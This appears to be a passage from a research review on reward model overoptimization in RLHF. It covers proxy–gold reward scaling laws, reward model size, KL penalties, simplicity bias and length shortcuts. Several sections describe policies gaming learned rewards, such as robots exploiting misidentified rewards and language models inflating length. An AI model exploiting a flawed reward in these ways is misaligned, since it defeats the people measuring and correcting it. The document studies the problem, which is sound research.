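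In the proof, the gold reward of each response is an independent draw from a normal distribution, and two separate ceilings limit the gain in reward. The first comes from the KL budget. Raising the mean of a normal distribution by t standard deviations requires a KL divergence of at least t²/2 nats, so a budget of K nats allows a gain of at most √(2K) standard deviations. The second comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The policy has learned nothing about any other response, so choosing one gives only an average reward. At best, it picks the top response out of the 2pM, whose expected reward is at most about √(2 log(2pM)) standard deviations above the mean.

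Aouad and colleagues show that a policy can come close to the ceiling by comparing every pair among √(2M) responses. This takes at most M comparisons and gives the complete ranking, from which the policy picks the best suitable response that its KL budget allows. Because log √(2M) is half of log(2M), this method falls short of the ceiling by a factor of at most about √2 for large budgets and datasets. With noisy labels, they rank responses by the share of comparisons each one wins, and the gain still grows in the same way.

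If 1% of responses suit a given prompt, the data ceiling is 3.3 standard deviations for 10,000 comparisons, 3.9 for 100,000 and 4.5 for a million. The matching KL budgets are 5.3, 7.6 and 9.9 nats. Ten times as much data therefore justifies about 2.3 more nats of optimization and yields a modest improvement.

To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They varied the data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each. Then they ran best-of-n with up to 8,192 responses on 128 new prompts and recorded the highest gold reward each proxy achieved. For the smallest proxy, the predicted curve in √(log M) accounted for 99.2% of the variation across ten dataset sizes, compared with 99.0% for a curve in log M, 80.3% for a curve in √M and 57.1% for a straight line in M. The tests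 could not distinguish √(log M) from log M for this proxy, but they favoured √(log M) for the two larger proxies with noiseless labels.

The pattern also held with noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the noiseless labels, although the fit was slightly worse.

The good fit supports the formula more than the explanation behind it. In the theory, a comparison gives the policy no information about responses outside the dataset, but every test prompt in the experiment was new, so whatever the proxies achieved came from generalizing. The theory can represent generalization only loosely, through p. It also describes the best achievable gain, which levels off when the data run out, so it doesn't explain why the gold reward falls when a policy is optimized against a flawed proxy.

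It also doesn't contain a neural network, so it makes no prediction about size. In the experiments, the same type of curve fits at 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, with different constants for each. This is evidence that the data law isn't specific to one size of reward model, but it doesn't show how much a larger reward model helps when the number of comparisons stays fixed.

### Later tests of reward model size

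Several groups have since optimized against reward models of different sizes, and most also found that larger reward models work better.

*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) compares reward models of 7 to 72 billion parameters, all trained on the same 82,000 preference pairs, by using them to train a 7-billion-parameter policy with reinforcement learning. The smallest reward model rewarded length. The policy trained with it wrote longer and longer answers and did much worse on the chat benchmark Arena-Hard under style-corrected scoring. With the 72-billion-parameter model, answer length stayed far more stable and the style-corrected score was the highest.

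The same report gives a rare direct comparison between enlarging a reward model and restraining the optimization. With the 7-billion-parameter reward model and a KL penalty, training stayed stable for 350 steps. Adding two measures extended this to 950 steps: averaging the loss within each response before averaging across responses, and squashing the scores to between −1 and 1. Squashing raised the ordinary Arena-Hard score from 48.7 to 50.8 but lowered the style-corrected score from 46.6 to 45.8, so it kept training stable without removing the bias toward style. In a separate test with an 8-billion-parameter policy and the largest reward model, training without the KL penalty or either measure did slightly better than training with all three.

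*RewardDance* (2025) reports a similar trend for image and video generation, with people rather than a gold model rating the final outputs. For the image generator Seedream-3.0, the ratings measured how well each image matched its prompt, on a scale up to 100:

| Reward model parameters | Accuracy on familiar types of image pair | Accuracy on other datasets | Human rating after reinforcement learning |
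|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | – | 74.1 |
| 1 billion | 64.7% | 69.1% | 74.9 |
| 2 billion | 69.4% | 69.6% | 75.3 |
| 4 billion | 65.4% | 71.9% | 79.5 |
| 8 billion | 74.9% | 71.9% | 81.6 |
| 26 billion | 78.4% | 80.9% | 84.8 |

The 4-billion-parameter reward model was less accurate than the 2-billion one on pairs similar to the training data, yet training with it produced a much better generator. Accuracy on other datasets predicted the outcome better, as one would expect if the hard part is scoring images unlike those in the training data. With a second generator, FLUX.1-dev, the ratings rose only from 70.7 to 73.6 between the smallest reward model and the largest. *RewardDance* also argues that large reward models resist hacking, citing scores that kept varying late in training. This is weak evidence, since a policy could exploit a reward model in varied ways. The human ratings are better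 evidence that size helped, though they don't show where the peak lies.

Some newer reward models are generative and write out which of two responses is better instead of giving each a number. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained such judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to imitate a 32-billion-parameter gold judge of short stories. They then used each judge to train a policy by online direct preference optimization (DPO), in which the policy writes two stories, the judge picks one, and training makes the chosen story more probable relative to the other. DPO can also lead to overoptimization. In 2024, Rafailov and colleagues found the same rise and fall for versions with no separate reward model.

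Raychev and colleagues had the gold judge compare stories from different stages of training and converted its verdicts into Elo ratings. Among judges that answered without reasoning first, each doubling in size was associated with a gain of about 136 points, enough to win 69% of comparisons. Increasing the judge's size still helped when it was already as large as the policy. A 4-billion-parameter policy reached 1,467 with a judge of its own size, 1,513 with an 8-billion-parameter judge and 1,630 with a 14-billion-parameter judge. Among judges that reasoned before answering, the 14-billion-parameter judge led to a slightly lower rating than the 8-billion-parameter one (1,437 against 1,488).

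These experiments also weaken Gao and colleagues' conjecture about test loss, although they measured accuracy rather than loss. At every size, reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge on a fixed set of stories more often than non-reasoning judges did, but they trained worse policies in seven of eight matched settings. An earlier version of one reasoning judge, with 79.2% accuracy, also trained a better policy than a later version with 82.3%.

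The gold judge may have favoured judges like itself, because it came from the same model family and also answered without reasoning. When a different model compared the best stories from the two kinds of policy, it preferred those from policies trained with non-reasoning judges in only 42 of 80 cases. In one setting, when the policy trained with the non-reasoning judge was at its highest-rated stage, 94% of its stories began with the same line. This suggests that the policy had found something the gold judge overrated, so the ratings may also overstate the benefit of size.

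A larger reward model can produce better policies on some tasks and worse ones on others. *Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du et al., 2024) compared reward models of 9 and 32 billion parameters trained on the same data. The larger one led to better policies on mathematics, code and science questions. Averaged over five benchmarks, one reinforcement learning method raised the score from 50.7 to 52.3 with the small reward model and to 53.5 with the large one. But on AlignBench, which tests general helpfulness, the small reward model gave clearly better results. Hou and colleagues suspect that the larger one overfitted noise in the human preferences.

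That explanation fits the theory of regularization more closely than Gao and colleagues' results could, because their labels contained no random mistakes. Labels for mathematics and code problems are also fairly clean, since answers are either right or wrong. Larger reward models may therefore help most where labels are clean, and help less or even hurt where labels are noisy. One benchmark and two model sizes can't establish this, but the possibility leaves a gap in the case for large reward models.

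Smaller reward models also do better in some tests without optimization. *SoliReward* (2025) found that a 14-billion-parameter reward model for video separated good from bad examples less clearly than an 8-billion-parameter one on unfamiliar data, perhaps because the larger model had too little training data. On the benchmark of hacked answers in *HARVE* (2026), a 20-billion-parameter reward model does worse than several smaller ones. In at least one robotics experiment, smaller networks did better outside the training data.

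### Policy size and KL penalties

Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and saw little sign that the larger one finds a reward model's errors sooner. The larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less from optimization, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between proxy and gold reward was also nearly the same. The result held with both a small and a large proxy, but they tried only two policy sizes.

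Hou and colleagues likewise found that larger policies gain less. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average improvement on reasoning tasks was 4.4% for a 9-billion-parameter policy and 1.9% for a 200-billion-parameter one. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), larger policies hacked less. Under the better of two reward designs, the hacking rate fell from 25.5% at 2 billion parameters to 11.9% at 32 billion.

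Raychev and colleagues report less reassuring results with a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge. Policies of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters were still near their best when training ended, after about 460 steps, but the 4-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 320 and the 8-billion one around step 130. This doesn't strictly contradict Gao and colleagues, who measured the peak by KL divergence rather than by training step, because a larger policy may move further with each step. But a developer who trains for a fixed number of steps would pass the peak sooner with the larger policy.

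Gao and colleagues' KL penalty worked much like early stopping and did not make up for a poor reward model. It also widened the gap between proxy and gold reward, so they used none in their other reinforcement learning experiments. Their algorithm limits how far the policy moves in each update, and this seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty, for reasons they could not explain. Raychev and colleagues varied DPO's equivalent of the KL penalty and got the best gold ratings with the weakest restraint, 1,122 points against 357 with the strongest. In that range the restraint mostly held back real improvement. The experience reported in *Nemotron-Cascade* suggests that restraint is more useful when the reward model is small.

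### Why size is not a clean test of complexity

A larger reward model usually starts from a better language model. When Gao and colleagues replaced a 3-million-parameter proxy with a 3-billion-parameter one, the new proxy could represent a wider range of functions and also had much better features from pretraining. Either change could have lowered β. If a small model can't distinguish a correct argument from a fluent one, it will tend to reward fluency, however well its developers regularize it.

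The choice of starting model can affect a reward model's accuracy more than size does. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, reward models built on Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B scored 93.2 and 93.6 on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model picks the better of two answers. One built on Qwen3-14B, with its reasoning mode off, scored 91.7. The two 14-billion-parameter models therefore differed by 1.5 points, while more than doubling the size of Qwen2.5 added only 0.4. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) also found large differences when it changed only the starting model and kept the same small preference dataset. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that the starting model's stage of post-training matters too, and that abilities acquired in post-training seem to carry over to the reward model. These comparisons measure accuracy, not behaviour under optimization, but they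 make it hard to attribute a larger reward model's advantage to parameter count alone.

Gao and colleagues' set-up has another confound. The gold model was itself a GPT-3 model with 6 billion parameters, so a 3-billion-parameter proxy probably resembled it more than a 3-million-parameter one did. Some of the larger proxy's apparent robustness could come from sharing the gold model's quirks, which wouldn't help if humans judged the outputs. Gao and colleagues warn that correlation between reward models might keep their results from transferring. The human ratings in *RewardDance* don't depend on a gold model, and they also favour large reward models.

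Larger reward models may also be simpler, in the sense that they need fewer adjustments to learn a task. The larger language models in Aghajanyan and colleagues' tests generally needed fewer. If the same is true of reward models, the robustness of the 3-billion-parameter proxy would be evidence that simplicity helps.

A cleaner experiment would hold the pretrained model and the comparisons fixed, vary only how many weights are trained, from the head alone to the whole network, and track the gold reward for each version under the same optimization. None of the studies above did this. They do show that developers who replace a large pretrained reward model with a small one to make it harder to exploit will usually make it easier to exploit.

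## Whether the simplest reward that fits is the intended one

Penalizing complexity in a reward model makes sense only if the simplest reward that fits the data is close to what people want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this condition fails for human behaviour in general, because the simplest explanations of what a person does include rewards unrelated to the person's goals.

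### Inferring goals from irrational behaviour

People often fail to choose what is best for them, so an observer who wants to infer their goals must also infer how they make decisions. The reward function R represents what a person wants, and the planner p is the procedure, biases included, that turns those wants into actions. A pair (p, R) fits if applying the planner to the reward produces the person's policy π, so that p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the policy perfectly, so more data cannot help.

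Any reward is consistent with a person's observed policy π, because it can be paired with a planner that ignores the reward and outputs π. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward. Whatever an observer does on the person's behalf, there is some reward under which the regret is at least half of the worst possible.

The usual response to such results is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an object's complexity by the length of the shortest program that outputs it (its Kolmogorov complexity, K). They describe three odd pairs that are about as simple as any pair can be. Suppose a reader always picks the longer of two answers. She may want nothing and just follow the rule "pick the longer answer". She may want only to follow that rule, and do so perfectly rationally. Or she may want to break the rule, but be so irrational that she always picks the option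 she wants least.

A short program can build each of these pairs from the policy. Conversely, any pair that fits gives the policy as soon as one runs the planner on the reward. It follows that

K(odd pair) ≤ K(π) + a little ≤ K(any pair that fits) + a little more

so no explanation of the reader's behaviour is much simpler than the odd ones. A similar argument shows that simplicity cannot distinguish a reward from its opposite. If p and R fit, so do −R and a planner that reverses the sign of its reward before doing what p does. The two reversals add only a few symbols.

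These results hold for any "reasonable" programming language. The restriction matters because one could design a language in which the true pair has the one-character program "0".

The last step is the claim that the pair people would consider sensible is much more complex than the odd ones, which Armstrong and Mindermann argue for but call a conjecture. A sensible pair has to specify how strong each bias is. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The pair also depends on what counts as a mistake, and opinions about that vary between cultures and with the order of the questions. Nobody has found a simple rule that extracts such a pair from behaviour.

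There are two objections to the conjecture. First, human behaviour is complex, and if it comes from goals and flawed planning, describing those may be the shortest way to generate it. Showing that the sensible pair is complex doesn't show that anything simpler generates the same behaviour. Second, the same argument seems to apply to physics. One could "explain" the universe with empty initial conditions and a law that lists every event, but nobody concludes from this that simplicity is useless in physics.

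The physics comparison is weaker than it looks. A theory that predicts every event gives physicists most of what they need, but an AI system that acts for someone needs to know which part of the behaviour is the goal, and it can't learn that from perfect prediction alone. The objection about the shortest description is stronger, but it doesn't solve the problem of opposites. Suppose that the sensible pair is the simplest and that reversing it adds 5 bits. A prior that halves the probability for every extra bit then puts the odds of the reversed reward at 1 to 32. That is an uncomfortable risk of pursuing the opposite of what someone wants, and watching more of their behaviour never changes it.

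Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people value or how rational they are. Reward modeling already includes one, because the Bradley–Terry model fixes the planner by assuming that people usually choose the response they value more. A reward and its reverse then predict opposite choices, so a few comparisons can distinguish them. The theorem therefore doesn't apply directly to reward models.

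This assumption does not account for systematic mistakes. If labelers pick longer answers because they are in a hurry, the fitted model represents them as valuing length. One alternative, used in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), is to model a person who is still discovering which actions are rewarding.

### Accurate rewards that produced failing robots

Even with the planner fixed, many rewards fit a finite set of comparisons. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied which of these rewards neural networks learn from random weights. They used simulated robots whose true reward is a known formula, and generated runs by making an expert policy act at random some of the time. Labelling every pair of 324 runs gave 52,326 comparisons.

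The reward networks had two hidden layers, of 128 and 64 units. They already had standard regularization, since training used weight decay, which penalizes large weights, and stopped when the loss on held-out data no longer improved. Tien and colleagues then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

| Task | Test accuracy of learned reward | Success rate with learned reward | Success rate with true reward |
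|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher (move an arm to a target) | 96.6% | 0.10 | 0.83 |
| Feeding (bring food to a person's mouth) | 97.6% | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 0.01 | 0.97 |

In every task, the failing policy scored higher than the successful one under the learned reward (277 versus 124 in Feeding), so poor reinforcement learning doesn't explain the failures.

The Feeding robot moved the spoon past the person's mouth and behind the head. Let x be the position of the spoon, with x = 0 at the mouth and negative values in front of the face. The true reward contains a term like −|x|, which is highest at the mouth. In nearly all the training runs the spoon approached from the front, where −|x| equals x. The network learned a function close to x, which keeps increasing behind the head. This is the same mistake as fitting the straight line in the length example, and a preference for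 simple functions encourages it.

The Reacher robot folded its arm and spun because the learned reward gave joint speed a small positive weight. The network learned this weight because high-reward states in the training runs also had slightly higher joint speeds. The weight hardly mattered for ordinary runs, but speed can increase far more than the other inputs, and the policy increased it until it dominated the score. The intended reward is simpler than the learned one in at least one sense, since it ignores joint speed.

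The two failures call for different remedies. Tien and colleagues found that removing distractors, the inputs that don't affect the true reward, greatly improved results in Reacher, almost in proportion to the number removed. It didn't help in Feeding, because the true reward there uses the misleading input, the signed distance.

Removing information about the food from the reward network's inputs cut the robot's success rate from 97% to 4%. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food, so the missing information harmed the learned reward rather than the policy.

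In Itch Scratching, the robot must touch the right spot, move a minimum distance from its last point of contact, and not press too hard. The network's inputs contained enough information to determine this, yet it failed even with more data, more capacity and no distractors. Performance improved greatly when Tien and colleagues added one input indicating whether a scratch had just happened, which makes the intended reward a simple function of the inputs.

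The true reward in HalfCheetah, a simulated runner, is simple because it depends almost entirely on forward speed, which is one of the reward model's inputs. With 7,140 comparisons, the learned reward rated the policy trained on the true reward about as highly as the policy trained on the learned reward. With 52,326, it rated the policy trained on the true reward higher. The policy trained on the learned reward still performed poorly, but Tien and colleagues attribute this to reinforcement learning.

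Chance also affects which reward a network learns. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built small grid worlds in which an agent carries a glass of water to a goal. The water ripples while the agent moves and settles when it stops, so in direct runs to the goal, calm water predicts success. When they repeated standard training with five random seeds, the results depended mostly on how many of the learned rewards favored calm water instead of reaching the goal. In a version with lava, the average return was 8.7 (standard deviation 12.8). Choosing comparisons that reduced uncertainty about the reward, and ranking the runs completely, raised the average to 17.7 and cut the standard deviation to 2.0. This improvement, which is only weakly significant, came from better evidence rather than a simpler network.

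### Does a larger network learn a worse reward?

To test the effect of capacity, Tien and colleagues compared learned rewards with the true reward directly, using EPIC, a distance that Gleave, Dennis and colleagues introduced in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020). Judging a reward by the policy it produces can hide errors. Suppose a user prefers A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks A first, C second and B third. The agent still goes to A, so the error shows only when A is unavailable.

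EPIC first removes differences that cannot affect which policy is best. Paying a robot for each step towards a door, and charging it the same amount for each step away, changes the reward at almost every step but leaves the best policy unchanged. In general, one can add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ is any bounded function of the state and γ is the rate at which future rewards lose value. EPIC cancels such terms by averaging over randomly chosen states and actions. It then calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of transitions and converts it to a distance:

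distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

This gives 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposites. In the capacity test, the larger network had roughly ten times as many weights as the smaller one:

| Hidden layers | Distance on states from reward training | Correlation | Distance on states from policy training | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128, 64 | 0.233 | 0.89 | 0.598 | 0.28 |
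| 256, 256, 256 | 0.210 | 0.91 | 0.707 | 0.00 |

The larger network matched the true reward slightly better on its training data, but on the states that optimization reached, its scores had no correlation with the true reward. This is consistent with the extra capacity fitting details that don't generalize. Random label errors had a similar effect in Feeding. Compared with perfect labels, they brought the learned reward closer to the true one on the training states (0.136 against 0.165) but moved it further away on states from policy training (0.164 against 0.130).

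The capacity result is a single comparison between two networks, and Tien and colleagues don't say which task it comes from. Their policy results varied with the amount of data and the task. With 780 comparisons, larger networks produced worse policies. With 52,326, success in Feeding rose steadily with capacity, while in Reacher it rose at first and then fell below the level of the smallest network. The researchers had tuned the training settings for each size of network and dataset.

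Gleave and colleagues prove that a small EPIC distance limits regret, but the limit grows in proportion to how much more often a transition occurs under the optimized policy than in the chosen set. If the policy spins an arm at speeds that are a thousand times rarer in the set, the guarantee is a thousand times weaker. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that EPIC's averaging step can also evaluate a learned reward on transitions unlike any in its training data, where its values are inaccurate. *STARC* (2023) proves that no distance of this type guarantees low regret in general. The correlations are still informative, but they don't show how much worse the larger network's policy would be.

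### Smaller language models that lean on length

Larger models did better in experiments by Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They studied DPO and two relatives, IPO and SLiC, which train the policy on a fixed set of comparisons without a separate reward model. The policy encodes a reward anyway. Rearranging the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty shows that the implied reward is

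r = β log(policy probability / starting probability)

plus a constant for each prompt. Training increases this quantity for chosen responses relative to rejected ones.

In one study, researchers trained Pythia language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using seven values of β. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. The models' win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. The smallest model moved furthest from its starting point and overoptimized almost immediately. The 6.9-billion-parameter model overoptimized less, and with IPO it did so little or not at all.

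To measure how much each policy relied on length, they sampled its responses to new prompts and fitted a regression:

log(policy probability / starting probability) = γ × length + error

Here γ is a fitted constant, and R² is the share of the variation in the left-hand side that length accounts for. If R² is 1, the implied reward is just a multiple of length. R² was much higher for the 1-billion-parameter model than for the two larger ones. The left-hand side adds up one term per token, so some dependence on length is built in, but that is true of all three sizes.

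R² was also higher at smaller KL budgets for every model size. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that a model extrapolates more from simple features when its capacity is limited, either by having few parameters or by having to stay near the starting policy. If so, a strong KL penalty, which is itself a regularizer, pushes the implied reward towards shortcuts.

But reliance on length isn't the whole cause of overoptimization, because overoptimization was worst at large KL budgets, where that reliance was weaker. Adding a length correction to the 2.8-billion-parameter model didn't stop overoptimization and may have made it worse.

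They also explain why so many solutions fit the data. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and the dataset contains two contradictory comparisons of the first two. The DPO loss is minimized whenever the probabilities of those two responses have changed by the same factor from their starting values. If all three responses start out equally likely, a policy that splits its probability evenly between the first two minimizes the loss. So does a policy that puts almost all its probability on the third, which nobody has judged, and splits the rest evenly between the first two. Both policies fit the comparisons equally well, so a regularizer has to determine which one training favors.

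### Why length is such an easy shortcut

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained reward models based on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA and optimized policies against them. People and other sources of labels preferred longer answers only slightly more often than shorter ones, yet the learned scores depended heavily on length:

| Dataset | How often the longer answer wins | Accuracy of the reward model | Correlation of score with length | Share of reward gain not due to length |
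|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (general questions) | 55.7% | 61.5% | 0.72 | 2% |
| Stack (technical questions) | 59.6% | 70% | 0.55 | 53% |
| RLCD (dialogue) | 63.1% | 80% | 0.67 | 27% |

The last column compares responses of similar length before and after reinforcement learning. On WebGPT, almost all of the gain came from longer responses. According to simulated judges, a reward that only favoured a longer target length did about as well as the learned reward on each dataset.

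Of the three datasets, the preference for length is weakest in WebGPT, but the reward model relies on length most there and is also least accurate. One explanation is that the network relies on a shortcut when it cannot learn much else, although three datasets are too few to establish this.

Singhal and colleagues recorded the score difference for each training pair over several passes through the data to see what the reward models were learning. Most differences stayed near zero. The models were confidently right mostly on pairs where people chose the longer answer, and confidently wrong mostly on pairs where people chose the shorter one. A small set of easy examples may therefore have taught the models to favor length. Singhal and colleagues left the first pass out of this analysis, so it shows that the models learned length confidently, but not that they learned it first.

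Evidence about what networks learn first comes from other kinds of network. The review *Position* (2026) describes experiments in which networks first learned how classes differ on average, then how features vary together, and only later more complicated patterns. Language models similarly learn the frequencies of single words and word pairs early in training. The pattern holds across model sizes and architectures. The review cautions that networks may favour patterns that are common in the data, which also happen to be simple.

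*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves a condition for this in a simplified classifier. Let s and c be the strengths of the shortcut and the intended feature, and let a be the share of examples in which the shortcut agrees with the label. Early in training, the network learns the shortcut faster if

s × (2a − 1) > c

For the datasets in the table, a ranges from 0.557 to 0.631, so length would have to be roughly four to nine times as strong as the intended feature. That is plausible, since length is much easier to detect in an answer than correctness. The true threshold is probably lower, because the intended feature doesn't predict noisy human labels perfectly either.

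Balancing the training data so that length doesn't predict which response is preferred doesn't always stop a reward model from relying on length. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the RLCD data this way, the correlation between score and length fell only from 0.67 to 0.62. A finding by Moya and colleagues about DPO, cited in *Selective Tie Learning* (2026), may explain why. They attribute reliance on a shortcut both to how much more of it the chosen responses contain on average and to how strongly it correlates with the intended feature. Balancing removes the average difference but can leave the correlation.

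Shortcuts are common in newer reward models too. *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) reports that reward models for images and text learned to recognize bad answers from the wording alone. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, most of them among the best available. All five scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it included an expression of doubt. Adding doubt to correct answers cut accuracy by 22.6% on average. In *HARVE*'s benchmark, one 3-billion-parameter model scored the good answer above a version without its hedges only 21% of the time.

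But several newer models that Fein and colleagues tested penalize length. The models' developers had curated the training data to prevent a preference for long answers, and the models sometimes score a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Penalizing length is also a simple rule. Other biases were more complex. Removing a single direction from the model's internal features greatly reduced the effects of length and expressed doubt, but not those of flattery or of a particular language model's writing style. A preference for simple rewards might therefore weaken some biases in current reward models while strengthening others.

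### When the simple feature is the right one

Whether simplicity bias helps depends on which feature is easier to learn. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) shows this using images of digits that contain an extra pixel giving away the label. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard optimizer, favours the dominant feature, while Muon learns features more evenly. On images where the pixel no longer reliably indicated the label, stochastic gradient descent did better if the pixel was faint, because the digit itself was then the dominant feature, and Muon did better if the pixel was bright.

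Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain the bias in terms of data compression. On their account, a network favours the rule that gives the shortest total description, counting both the rule itself and the labels once the rule is known. It favours a more complex rule only when there are enough examples for the rule's better predictions to shorten the description of the labels by more than the rule's extra length. The networks they tested on a partly artificial benchmark moved from one feature to another in the predicted order.

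An invented example shows what this implies for reward models. Suppose that length predicts 63% of preferences and takes 10 bits to describe. The quality of the content predicts 75% and takes 1,000 bits. A third rule combines content with the habits of the particular labelers, which predicts 80% of the recorded labels but takes 5,000 bits. The total costs in bits are:

| Rule | 1,000 comparisons | 10,000 comparisons | 100,000 comparisons |
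|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 961 | 9,517 | 95,077 |
| Content | 1,811 | 9,113 | 82,128 |
| Content and labelers' habits | 5,722 | 12,219 | 77,193 |

The network bases its reward on length when trained on 1,000 comparisons, on content when trained on 10,000, and on the labelers' habits when trained on 100,000. Adding data therefore helps at first, by stopping the network from using length as a shortcut, but eventually leads it to learn a reward that nobody wants.

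Pretraining shortens the description of the intended rule. If a language model already represents the quality of an answer, describing the content rule might take 100 bits instead of 1,000, and about 650 comparisons, instead of about 7,100, would then be enough to favor it over the length rule. The extra input in Itch Scratching also shortened the description of the intended rule for the robot.

This explains much of the apparent conflict between the two capacity results. Tien and colleagues' networks had no pretraining, so the larger ones gained flexibility without gaining better features, whereas the larger Pythia models and the larger reward models in Gao and colleagues' experiments gained both. Dataset size also matters, since extra capacity did harm most consistently with 780 comparisons. The studies differ in too many other ways to settle the matter. For example, Rafailov and colleagues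 changed the size of the policy and the reward together, and they used GPT-4 as the judge.

Better features seem to help models escape shortcuts more than extra capacity does. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) cites a 2020 study in which neither larger models nor standard regularization overcame simplicity bias. The study didn't test reward models.

In the invented example, suppose a regularizer multiplies the number of bits used to describe each rule by ten. With 100,000 comparisons, the content rule now needs fewer total bits than the labelers' habits (91,128 against 122,193), so regularization helps. With 10,000 comparisons, the length rule now needs fewer than the content rule (9,607 against 18,113), so the same regularization hurts. But if pretraining has already reduced the content rule to 100 bits before the multiplication, the content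 rule still needs fewer than the length rule with 10,000 comparisons (9,113 against 9,607). A complexity penalty should therefore be safer for a reward model built on a strong language model than for one trained from scratch.

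## Penalties on weights, hidden states and scores

A developer can keep a large pretrained reward model and still push it toward simpler functions by adding a penalty to its training loss:

total loss = preference loss + λ × penalty

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Weight decay, the oldest version, penalizes large weights. Newer versions act on the scores, or on the hidden states, which are the internal features that the network computes for each response.

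### Weight decay, dropout and early stopping

Weight decay, also called L2 regularization, penalizes the sum of the squared weights. This shrinks each weight toward zero unless the data support a larger value, which favours functions that change slowly as the input changes. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units at each training step, so the network can't depend on any one of them. Early stopping, which ends training once the held-out loss stops improving, also keeps weights and scores smaller, because both tend to grow during training.

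In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents on simulated robots and Atari games, with rewards learned from people's choices between video clips of one or two seconds. They regularized the reward model with an L2 penalty, held out about 37% (1/e) of the comparisons, and adjusted the penalty's coefficient, λ, to keep the held-out loss between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) reused the scheme, starting λ at 0.0001 and changing it by 0.1% per training step, so doubling the penalty takes about 700 steps.

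The lower limit of 1.1 is unusual. Under this rule, a reward model that does almost as well on new comparisons as on old ones counts as too simple, and the penalty weakens.

Christiano and colleagues also limited the influence of labelling mistakes by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time. The predicted chance of choosing A over B becomes 0.9 × σ(gap) + 0.05, where the gap is A's score minus B's. If the response the labeller rejected scores five points higher, the loss is then 2.9 instead of 5.0. A wider lead hardly raises the loss, so one mislabelled pair can't pull the scores very far.

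Christiano and colleagues removed parts of their method one at a time and measured the agents' true reward. One version had no L2 penalty, which left dropout as the only regularization. The paper plots this version's results but does not discuss them. Even a clear difference would reveal little about a fixed reward model, because theirs was still being trained on comparisons of the agent's latest behaviour. When all the comparisons came from the start of training, performance was poor even with the L2 penalty. On Pong, some of these agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies.

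Tien and colleagues' robots failed even though their reward networks had both weight decay and early stopping, so these methods evidently don't prevent overoptimization. Neither study isolates how much they reduce it when a policy optimizes hard against a fixed reward model. The adaptive rule responds to the gap between training and held-out loss. In ordinary RLHF, if both sets of comparisons come from the starting policy, that gap doesn't measure the reward model's errors on the responses that optimization produces later.

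### Why smaller scores can look safer

Christiano and colleagues rescaled the learned rewards to a constant standard deviation before passing them to the agent. Without this step, a penalty can appear to make a reward model more robust just by shrinking its scores, because multiplying every score by c at a fixed β changes the best policy in the same way as changing the KL coefficient to β/c.

The effect can be large. Suppose the scores under the starting policy are normally distributed with standard deviation s. The best policy then has a KL divergence of s²/(2β²). With s = 1 and β = 0.05 this is 200 nats, and halving the scores cuts it to 50. Suppose also that the gold reward follows Gao and colleagues' law for reinforcement learning, R = d(1 − 0.4 log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence:

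| | Original scores | Halved scores |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 200 nats | 50 nats |
| d | 14.1 | 7.1 |
| Gold reward | −0.8 | 1.5 |

The two reward models rank every response identically. A developer could have got the second model's policy from the first by setting β to 0.1, so the apparent fix for overoptimization did not require a different reward model.

Researchers can avoid this mistake by comparing gold rewards at equal KL divergence, tuning β separately for each reward model, rescaling the scores as Christiano and colleagues did, or using best-of-n. If a regularizer still helps under one of these conditions, it has changed the ranking of responses or the relative sizes of the gaps between their scores, which no choice of β can do.

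### Keeping the pretrained features

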